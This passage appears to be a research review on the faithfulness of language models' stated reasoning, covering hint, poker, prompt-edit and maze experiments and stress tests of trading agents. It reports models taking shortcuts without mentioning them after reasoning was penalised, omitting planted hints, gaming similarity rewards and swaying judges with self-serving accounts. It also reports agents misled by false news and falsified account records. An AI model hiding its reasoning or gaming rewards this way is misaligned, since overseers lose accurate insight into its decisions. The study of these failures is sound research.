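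*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that an agent's own account of its actions can also sway judge models, even when the record contradicts it. This weakness matters when judge models score reasoning.

### A penalty that made shortcuts less visible

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. They give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The results come from a small run that wasn't part of any production model.

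During training, the terms the model uses when it openly discusses shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of its solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

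Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, although it comes from only two runs.

The result matters for any reward applied to reasoning text, because the developer wants to change how the model decides but the reward depends on what it writes. A model can avoid a penalty for discussing shortcuts either by taking fewer of them or by writing about them less. It can also earn a similarity reward either by basing its choice on the news or by writing as if it had.

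A similarity reward can also penalize honesty. Suppose the habit model adds a true sentence, "I pick Harbour on most days whatever the news," to the earlier two-step Harbour paragraph, which had a Faithfulness-Step score of 0.90. Nothing in the briefing resembles the new sentence. If its best cosine is 0.2, its alignment is 0.6, and the paragraph's score falls to 0.80. A judge that rates whether the evidence supports the reasoning would probably mark the paragraph down too.

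How much an admission lowers the score depends on where the influence came from. If the model admitted that the footer about the manager's shares had affected its choice, the sentence would match the footer and the score would fall little. Admitting to a habit learned in training would lower it more, because nothing in the briefing matches that habit. Sun and colleagues were worried about such habits, yet their reward discourages mentioning them. No experiment has yet shown a similarity reward suppressing these admissions, but Google's run shows that training can suppress admissions when they reduce the reward.

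Scoring only the final output may not avoid the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, describes a model that lost reward for mentioning a form of cheating in its output. The model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though the penalty didn't apply there. Rewarding a trading model for the explanation it gives clients could therefore change the private reasoning that comes first.

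### Rewards computed from embeddings

None of the critic or rubric cases used embeddings to compute the score. The closest case of a model gaming an embedding reward comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to translate between Chinese and Tibetan and to write Tibetan headlines, rewarding it for cosine similarity to a reference text.

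Zhang and colleagues use an encoder that places a sentence and its translation close together, so an output that mixes the two languages can still resemble the reference. They call this reward hacking and report that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese unless the reward also included a check on the script. The weakness is plausible, but their figures don't show a model exploiting it successfully. A model that did so should get a high similarity score, but the only run without the check for which they give a result scored 0.231, compared with 0.618 for the same reward with the check. Both runs also rewarded word overlap.

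Training on embedding similarity worked fairly well with the check in place and no reward for word overlap. The table compares the model before and after this training. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure word overlap with the reference.

| Task and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, similarity (rewarded) | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| Translation, BLEU (not rewarded) | 0.395 | 0.452 |
| Headlines, similarity (rewarded) | 0.577 | 0.640 |
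| Headlines, ROUGE-L (not rewarded) | 0.220 | 0.253 |

The unrewarded measures also improved, which suggests that the model's outputs got better. Zhang and colleagues compared this similarity-trained model with one trained to imitate all the reference texts directly. GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training, preferred the imitating model's translations by 59.2 to 33.5 per cent, but the similarity-trained model's headlines by 51.2 to 35.1 per cent. After translation training, the similarity-trained model also kept more of its ability to answer questions about Chinese texts.

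These gains, like those Pappone and colleagues found with a tutor's explanations, come from tasks in which the developer wants an output that resembles a good example. A translation that means the same as the reference succeeds however the model produced it. The training also put limited pressure on the score. The rewarded model reached a similarity of only 0.716 in translation, well below the 0.828 that the imitating model reached without being rewarded for similarity. That is too far below the scores the encoder gives good translations to show much about what would happen near the top of the scale.

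### Thresholds, limits on drift and outside judges

Both teams used thresholds, but in different ways. Zhang and colleagues gave no reward when the similarity s was below a threshold τ, and a reward of (s − τ)/(1 − τ) when it was above. With τ at 0.56, for example, a similarity of 0.72 earns 0.16/0.44 = 0.36. This avoids rewarding small differences between poor outputs, but the reward keeps rising until the output matches the reference perfectly.

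Wang and colleagues gave the same reward to every critique above their threshold, which removes the incentive to raise the score further. With a threshold of 0.9 on Faithfulness-Step, the pure copy that scored 1 and the paragraph that contained an inference and scored 0.95 would get equal rewards. A model could still easily get a weaker paragraph over the threshold by copying.

Wang and colleagues also withheld the similarity reward whenever the critic chose the wrong answer. Without this rule, the training reward stagnated or declined late in the run. The rule would be harder to apply to trading, where a profit or loss may be due to luck.

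Another safeguard is to limit how far training can move the model. The method Wang and colleagues used subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original model's. Zhang and colleagues relied on GRPO's limits on each update, a small learning rate and a single pass through the data. Such limits slow gaming, but training can still reward it, and Wang and colleagues saw repeated critiques when they trained for longer. Limiting drift can also preserve a fault in the original model, such as a habit of picking Harbour.

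With their safeguards in place, Wang and colleagues trained better critics by adding the similarity reward. The smaller critic averaged 0.634 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.616 without that reward. The paper prints the first average as 0.648, which doesn't match the individual scores. They then used each critic to train a chat model. Four judge models that had not been used to score the critics during training preferred the answers from the chat model trained with the similarity-rewarded critic, by 52.3 to 39.4 per cent on average. Those answers were shorter, so padding doesn't explain the preference.

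Having a human critique for comparison seems to have helped. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right 49 per cent of the time when it judged a critique unaided, and 86 per cent when it compared the critique's main points with the human's. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A trading developer could ask analysts to write arguments for a sample of days and have the judge compare the model's arguments with theirs, which would help it recognise sound ones.

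Outside judges help detect whether a model has learned to exploit the judge that trained it. The rubric results suggest that these judges should also use different criteria, because strong judges using the same rubric favored answers that judges without it rated worse.

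## Experiments that compare stated reasons with decisions

Researchers have run counterfactual tests on many real models, in which they change either the context or the written reasoning and check whether the decision changes too. Most of these experiments have used quiz questions, games and everyday requests, but researchers have begun to run similar tests on trading agents.

### Planted hints

One common design asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) found that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six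 kinds of hint on two newer models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young gave similar hints to twelve open models on 498 questions. Five of the hints were added text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a weak predictor of how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

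The rate depended much more on the kind of hint and on the judging method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a pipeline that first searched for keywords and then sent only the unclear cases to three other judge models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude) | Acknowledged (pipeline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
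| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in an answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the judges disagree. The pipeline's keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. If the reasoning mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds, the keyword search accepts it but Claude may reject it. Differences like this probably help explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent and the earlier figure was 39 per cent, although Young's hints were also more explicit.

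By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers they gave the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young describes this gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a client who reads only the final answer will miss most of these influences.

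If a hint changed the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it isn't fully faithful, because it leaves out an influence. The stated reasoning may still have contributed to the decision. The hint may have biased the reasoning, which then produced the answer, as with the footer about the fund manager's shares. The omission also doesn't show that the model meant to hide the hint. An explanation that does mention the hint is limited evidence of faithfulness, because it acknowledges only the influence that the researcher planted. Whether a model mentions a hint may depend on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

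We also need to know that the hint changed the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns that a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one run is not definitive evidence. Young ran each version of a question once, with settings that reduce this variation but may not remove it. Suppose that 2 per cent of answers would have switched to the hinted option by chance. With the professor hint, 34 per cent of answers switched, so chance would account for few of them. With the hint about an earlier choice, only 11 per cent switched, so chance would account for nearly a fifth of them, and in those cases it would be correct for the reasoning to leave out the hint.

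### A poker player that breaks its own rule

Hint experiments test whether a model's stated reasoning omits influences on its decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tests whether the decision follows from the stated reasoning. The study uses Texas Hold'em poker because a program can compute a reasonable action for every hand.

A hand's equity is the share of the pot it wins on average. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the size of the pot after that payment. If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Paying to stay in (calling) is profitable on average when equity is higher than the pot odds.

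The three models Wang tested nearly always carried out the decision they had written. When Wang had them state the decision on a labelled line, their actions contradicted it in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

Wang got a very different result from the same kind of response by using a parser that guessed the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the free text. The parser flagged contradictions in 26.4 per cent of Haiku's cases. It took the last phrase it recognised, which was frequently the wrong one because reasoning about poker often mentions several possible actions. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. These errors make the figure a misleading measure of how often Haiku's decisions contradicted its reasoning.

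The step from the reasoning to the decision was less reliable. In a separate test of Haiku and DeepSeek-Reasoner, the prompt told the model to write down its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision before acting. The rule was:

- fold if equity is below the pot odds
- raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds
- otherwise call

Haiku gave 1,928 complete responses, and 731 of its decisions differed from the program's. Wang could classify 653 of these errors:

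- In 37.8 per cent, Haiku's estimate of its equity was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4 per cent, Haiku had reasonable numbers and the right rule but reached a decision that didn't follow from them.
- The remaining 28.8 per cent were borderline hands.

In one of the misapplied cases, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so its equity was well above the threshold for raising, 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku restated the rule correctly but then called, explaining that calling was profitable and that its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. Calling was profitable, since with 50 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, it would gain 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average, ignoring later betting. But that is a reason to call rather than fold, and the rule said to raise.

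A judge model might well rate this paragraph's reasoning as consistent with the decision, since the last sentence supports a call. The mistake is easy to find only because the prompt made Haiku write its numbers and rule in a form a program could check. Trading decisions seldom come with such an exact rule, although a developer could require one.

In 99.5 per cent of the 218 cases where Haiku misapplied its rule, it erred on the side of caution, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that an inability to compare numbers would have produced errors in both directions, so Haiku must have been hedging. This doesn't quite follow, because the rule itself is aggressive. When nobody has bet, staying in costs nothing, so the pot odds are 0 and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. If most hands require a raise, most mistakes will be cautious, whatever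 their cause. The 99.5 per cent figure should therefore be compared with how often the rule required a raise.

A second experiment provides better evidence for hedging. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the share of decisions that misapplied the rule fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent. The new instruction also repeated that Haiku must raise above the threshold, even with a weak-looking hand, which may also have helped. The problem isn't common to all models, since misapplied rules made up only 8.4 per cent of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classified errors.

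These checks measure whether the decision is consistent with the stated numbers, not whether the numbers caused it. A model could decide to call from a vague impression of its cards, fill in the numbers afterwards, and still pass every check if the rule happened to recommend calling. To find out whether the numbers affected the decision, an experimenter would have to change the 0.42 to 0.10 in Haiku's own text and see whether it folded.

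### Changing the facts a reason depends on

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in responses to everyday prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. An investigating model proposes an explanation, runs 5 to 15 edited versions of the prompt, and compares how often the behaviour appears. The published evaluation used 30 responses per version, which largely avoids drawing conclusions from single runs.

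One case used a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including `max`, then adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B said that it returned 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake. When the names were changed to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Changes based on other explanations helped less. With a comment explaining what the two values did, the error rate was still about 73 per cent.

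The investigator, not Gemma, proposed that explanation. Two further examples test a model's own reasoning, using a version of Qwen3-8B that writes a chain of thought. In the first, a user gave the model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show in the list, in all 30 responses, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. If that were the reason, the show's position shouldn't matter much. But when the researchers moved it to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Random choice would select it about 4.3 times, so its fame seems to have had very little effect when it was at the end.

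In the other example, an omission, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the peace-seeking historical Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them the reasoning included nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model described the character as peace-seeking in only 3 of 30 responses.

A similarity score would be unlikely to detect either problem. *Phineas and Ferb* is on the list and is famous, so the stated reason is plausible and the choice follows from it. Karvonen and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and don't estimate how common such reasoning is.

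*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests the reasons a model gives for rejecting answer options. The options are things like films and people, each with a short profile. The model picks one, then names an option it ruled out and says what that option's profile lacks. Rastogi adds a sentence supplying the missing fact and asks the question again. If the objection mattered, the model should switch to the rejected option more often than it does when Rastogi adds an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

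In one item, Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later, and it had six films to choose from. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added that the director died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season did not cause this switch. The stated reason clearly mattered here, although the new answer wasn't one of the two films in the question.

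Across all items, the effect was small. The table shows the number of cases in which only one of the two added sentences moved the choice to the rejected option.

| Models and options | Items compared | Only the missing fact moved it | Only the irrelevant sentence moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | about 380 | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | about 310 | 10 | 6 |
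| First three models, six options | about 550 | 32 | 15 |

Only the result in the first row remained significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons. Even there, the net effect was 18 of about 380 items, or less than 5 per cent. The added sentences also differed from the irrelevant ones in other ways, such as how naturally they read.

The clearest result was unrelated to the model's stated reason. With six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected rival switched the choice to that rival in 36 cases where adding the same sentence to an option the model hadn't mentioned did not switch the choice to that option. The reverse happened in only 9 cases. The rejected rival is usually the model's second choice, so almost any change to it may be enough to change the decision. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of these switches would have looked like evidence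 that the model's reasons were faithful.

Rastogi also had trouble with parsing. In 17.1 per cent of the responses that could be checked, an early program recorded the model's choice as the option the model had just rejected. This error would have produced six significant comparisons instead of four if it had not been corrected.

About 32 per cent of the model's specific objections were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Checking the objections against the profile could have caught these errors without an experiment.

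### When a true reason changes nothing

A model that doesn't switch after Rastogi supplies the missing fact may have had other objections to the same option. Arunkumar (2026) works out the logic of this problem in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, where a fixed set of rules decides whether to grant a request and a language model only explains the refusal. The experiment therefore tests advice, not the model's account of its own decision, but the exact rules make it possible to compute the effect of every change.

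A family in the United States is ineligible for public housing if its assets exceed $100,000 or if it owns a home it could live in. In a case where both applied, Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because it owned the home.

In general, an explanation is useful only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent reason for the refusal. If the reasons are {assets} and {home}, it has to cite both facts. If they are {assets, income} and {income, home}, income alone is enough, because changing it would remove both reasons.

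Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models. For the smaller open models, when a refusal had only one reason, whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted very well whether acting on the explanation could work (AUROC 0.93). When several reasons applied, it predicted this no better than chance (0.49). Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, 37 per cent would have left a person who followed them with another refusal. The most capable models did much better, giving a workable explanation in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, although most of the reasoning and frontier models fell below 80 per cent when there were four or more.

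Arunkumar asked judge models whether the reasons given were correct, and they approved nearly every explanation. A strong judge's ratings tracked the computed outcomes when it was asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, so the wording of the question mattered a great deal. Trade-R1's judge rates whether the news supports the reasoning, which is closer to the question about correctness.

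Experiments that change one thing at a time can miss a reason when another reason is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a language model that picks stocks would buy Harbour Lines if the company had either a grain contract or cheaper fuel, and the company has both. If an experimenter cancels only the contract, the model will still buy, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the contract was not a reason. Cancelling the contract and raising the fuel price together is a fairer test.

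*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) is the only study here that uses financial decisions. It describes a system in which a language model reviews alerts about possible money laundering, recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating each one, and cites its evidence. The researchers then remove an important piece of cited evidence and run the model again. They expect the model to stop citing that evidence and to adjust its explanation or decision accordingly.

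| System | Citations that exist | Sentences the evidence supports | Expected response to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In the middle row, nearly all the citations were real and most sentences had support, but the model responded as expected to only 57 per cent of removals. The removal test comes closer to measuring faithfulness than the checks on grounding do.

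But the study is weak evidence for that gap. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models, they used synthetic alerts, and they refer readers to a description of the test that isn't in the paper. The removal score also combines two things, one much easier than the other. A program in the system already rejects citations to missing evidence, so the model is almost certain to stop citing a removed item. The full system also used counterfactual checks much like the test it then did well on. And when the remaining evidence still justifies escalating an alert, a model that keeps its decision is behaving correctly.

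They also report how often the system could find a small change that would reverse a decision. They used a separate set of rules or a simpler scoring model to determine whether the decision would reverse, so that figure is weak evidence about the language model's own choices.

### Cutting, replacing and removing reasoning

Other experiments interfere with the reasoning and keep the facts unchanged. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. The model sees the whole maze as text and reasons before each step.

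The researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately. The choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated its choice in the text, it usually did so after that point, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the second half could therefore be post hoc, though the model might also have been checking a choice that could still have changed.

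The model's beliefs about the maze explained few of the changes in its preferred direction. At intermediate points, the researchers asked it six questions about its current situation. Its preferred direction changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In three failures the researchers describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

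The 14 out of 682 is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. The maze was fully visible and about 83 per cent of the model's answers were correct throughout, so it often had nothing to correct. The model could easily have changed direction because it planned a better route, without changing its beliefs about where the walls are. Checking this would require asking the model about its route.

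Changing the reasoning text had a large effect on the model's choice of move. Okcu and colleagues took a description of one situation and attached the start of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move from the attached reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for the situation described only 0.13 to 0.17. They also added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the choice every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

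So the written reasoning can influence what this model does, as causal faithfulness requires. But the added sentence named a move, and the model may have followed the latest suggestion without weighing the arguments in its reasoning. For the stock model, a better test would insert an argument about Calder Bank's prospects without the conclusion "so buy Calder", and leave the model to draw it.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector scores 5 points and the cooperator scores 0. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The best strategy depends on the opponent, so the model has to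 work out which kind of opponent it is facing. It played 250 games against five kinds of opponent.

They stopped the reasoning after each sentence and asked the model to identify its opponent and choose a move. Its view of the opponent usually settled first, 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move. Its choice of move settled only at a median of 98 per cent. In the maze, the choice had settled halfway through, so how much of the reasoning comes after the decision probably depends a lot on the model and the task.

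The researchers also removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the later sentences changed. In one game, the model wrote that its opponent had cooperated in almost every round. Removing that sentence changed the model's predictions for the later sentences in which it decided what strategy the opponent was using. This shows that parts of the reasoning depend on one another, but the researchers measured the effect on the later text, not on the final move. A habit model's justification could have the same internal connections and no effect on its pick.

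Reasoning made the model worse against tit-for-tat. The probability it gave to the best move fell from 0.713 before reasoning to 0.352 afterwards. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where the model finally misidentified this opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly at some earlier point. The reasoning appears to have changed the decision, so reasoning can influence a choice and still be wrong, as when the model misread the fuel price and bought an oil producer.

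A tool called the Jacobian lens also found concepts missing from the written reasoning. It estimates which words the model's internal activity at each point would make it more likely to produce. In 73.9 per cent of rounds, these included words such as "exploit" that never appeared in the reasoning. The tool lists 20 candidate words at every point in a long text, which makes this high rate less surprising. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube suggest removing these concepts from the model's activity in future work. Until somebody does, we can't say that the unmentioned concept of exploitation affected the move.

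### Whether explanations help predict decisions

The most favourable results for stated reasons come from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models read short descriptions drawn from seven data sets, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model made a yes-or-no decision and explained it. Five other models then predicted its decision on a case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

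They measure the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. A useless explanation has a gain of 0, and a misleading one has a negative gain.

This measure would distinguish the news model from the habit model. Suppose that a predictor with no explanation guesses correctly on half of the 20 mornings when the experimenter reversed the news. After reading the paragraph about grain and fuel, the predictor expects the model to drop Harbour. The news model dropped Harbour on 18 of the 20 mornings, so its gain is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. The habit model bought Harbour on all 20, so its gain is (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

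All 18 real models had positive gains, from 0.11 to 0.37. For the best model, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The results were similar when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. That suggests the explanations contain information specific to the model, not just sensible arguments that anyone could have written.

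The explanations still left most of the predictors' errors uncorrected. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

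A positive gain shows that explanations carry information about a model's behaviour, but not that they accurately describe how it makes decisions. If salary and job level are correlated, an explanation that cites salary will help predict the decisions of a model that uses job level.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on the odd behaviours from everyday prompts, but explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not help predictors that could already read the exchange. The tasks probably explain much of the difference from Mayne and colleagues' result. Mayne and colleagues used tidy descriptions with a few features, while Karvonen and colleagues deliberately looked for unexpected behaviour, where a model's explanation is more likely to fail. Neither result transfers directly to trading, because a daily market briefing has many more details than a patient's description, and an ordinary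 stock pick isn't a strange mistake.

Mayne and colleagues designed their measure partly because developers lacked one. Anthropic wrote in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". According to Karvonen and colleagues, in that card and the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used tools that read the models' internal activity to look for unstated influences, such as awareness of being tested. Nobody knows the right answer in those cases, so the results are hard to check.

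Karvonen and colleagues therefore tried three such tools on prompt edits whose effects they had already measured. A predictor that could use the tools was no better at identifying which edits would change a model's behaviour than one that only read the exchange. The tools' output usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified the detail as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed it.

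## Stress tests and records of trading agents

A trading agent is a language model connected to software that fetches news and prices, tracks an account and places orders. Researchers mostly judge these agents by their returns, but several teams have changed what the agents read or compared their written reasons with their trades. Some of these experiments address the worry behind Trade-R1 that a model buys shares it has memorized as past winners and then finds reasons in the news.

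### When the news changes and the trade does not

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tested five published agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They chose ten large American companies and 30 important dates for each, between January 2022 and June 2023. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so the model could have learned what happened next. For each date, they changed or removed events such as earnings reports, replaced the price history, or altered financial indicators in the agent's inputs. They then compared the new prediction with the one the agent had made from the real data.

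| Agent | Predictions unchanged | Average shift in confidence when unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 82.1% | 0.13 |
| QuantAgent | 77.9% | 0.16 |
| FinAgent | 72.5% | 0.22 |
| FinCON | 71.4% | 0.25 |
| TradingAgents | 69.0% | 0.30 |

A similarity score would miss this failure if an agent, like the habit model, found support for its prediction in whichever briefing it received. Li and colleagues measured predictions and confidence but not explanations, so we don't know how often the agents did this.

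They conclude that the agents mostly recite memorised history. The table alone doesn't establish that, because an agent may reasonably keep its prediction when the altered item is minor or other evidence supports it. The shifts in confidence also show that the agents didn't ignore the changes. The percentages also need a baseline, because an agent that ignored its inputs and chose at random, buying 80 per cent of the time, holding 10 per cent and selling 10 per cent, would repeat its own answer 66 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²).

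Two other experiments in *Profit Mirage* make memory a more likely explanation. GPT-4o and two other models scored between 85 and 93 per cent, on average, on four kinds of question about past prices and events. The agents' Sharpe ratios were also 51 to 62 per cent lower in a half-year of 2024, after the training data ended, than in a half-year of 2021, although the market rose by about 13 per cent in both periods.

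Li and colleagues' remedy, FactFin, has the language model write a trading program instead of choosing trades itself. The programs' decisions stayed the same after only 24 to 34 per cent of alterations. But FactFin selects programs partly for a low value on this measure, so the result has the same weakness as Trade-R1's 0.974. A program that picked buy, hold or sell at random would give the same answer a third of the time and look just as responsive. FactFin's advantage is that anyone can read the program and see how it turns inputs into orders, though not why the model wrote it that way.

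Hiding the company's identity is a more direct test of memory. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Jackson Wang, 2026), agents built on five models traded before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 sharp falls on bad news. Each agent made every decision twice, once with the company's name and once with names and dates masked and prices rescaled. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given only a share's ticker symbol and the dates, it predicted the share's direction correctly for 59.2 per cent of announcements before its training cutoff and 53.3 per cent of later ones. An agent based on Google's Gemini that saw the names earned 0.326 per cent per announcement before the cutoff and lost 0.255 per cent after it.

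The same study found a pattern close to the Harbour habit. After a share price fell, the agent had to describe the news, judge whether it changed the company's earnings, and estimate how large a fall the news justified before deciding. The Gemini-based agent called almost every fall an overreaction and bought 96 per cent of the time. Each answer could describe that day's news accurately and give a sensible case for buying, even though the details of the news hardly affected the decision. The agent may have relied on a general assumption that markets overreact, but a faithful explanation would then have to include that assumption.

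A model's memory doesn't always improve its results on past data. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which removing company names from headlines improved returns on past data, because the model's general knowledge of the company had distracted it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) attributes a substantial share of models' apparent forecasting skill to memorisation, but says the share depends on the task, the model and the prompt. Developers therefore have to test each agent individually.

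### Disturbing one part of an agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of trading agent on a replay of one October's trading in about 100 American shares. Adaptive agents decide which tools to use, while procedural agents follow fixed stages. The researchers disturbed one part of the system at a time and compared the results with an undisturbed run.

| What changed | Return, adaptive | Return, procedural |
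|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.81% | 0.91% or 0.99% |
| Real news added | 11.59% | not given |
| False news added | 5.26% | 5.83% |
| Instructions altered | 0.89% | 0.57% |
| Trading history falsified | 1.88% | −0.17% |
| Reported holdings falsified | 9.83% | −61.02% |

The false-news test is the most relevant to faithfulness because the researchers left the prices unchanged. If the false news caused the adaptive agent's return to fall from 11.59 to 5.26 per cent, then it affected the agent's trades, as it must have for any explanation that cites the news to be true. But returns can differ between runs with identical inputs, so the news may not have caused the fall. The fall also doesn't show which trades changed or whether the agent's reasons changed with them.

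Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83 per cent return as close to its undisturbed result and conclude that its fixed stages partly protected it. But its undisturbed return in their other tests was below 1 per cent, so the figures don't support that conclusion.

The remaining rows concern robustness. When the account record falsely showed that the adaptive agent held none of a certain share, the agent kept buying more. The procedural agent kept selling shares that the record falsely showed it still held, until it had lost most of its money. Both agents relied on the record, and an agent that relies on a false record may still report its reasons truthfully. For example, "I hold none, so I will buy some" would have been a faithful explanation of the adaptive agent's bad trade.

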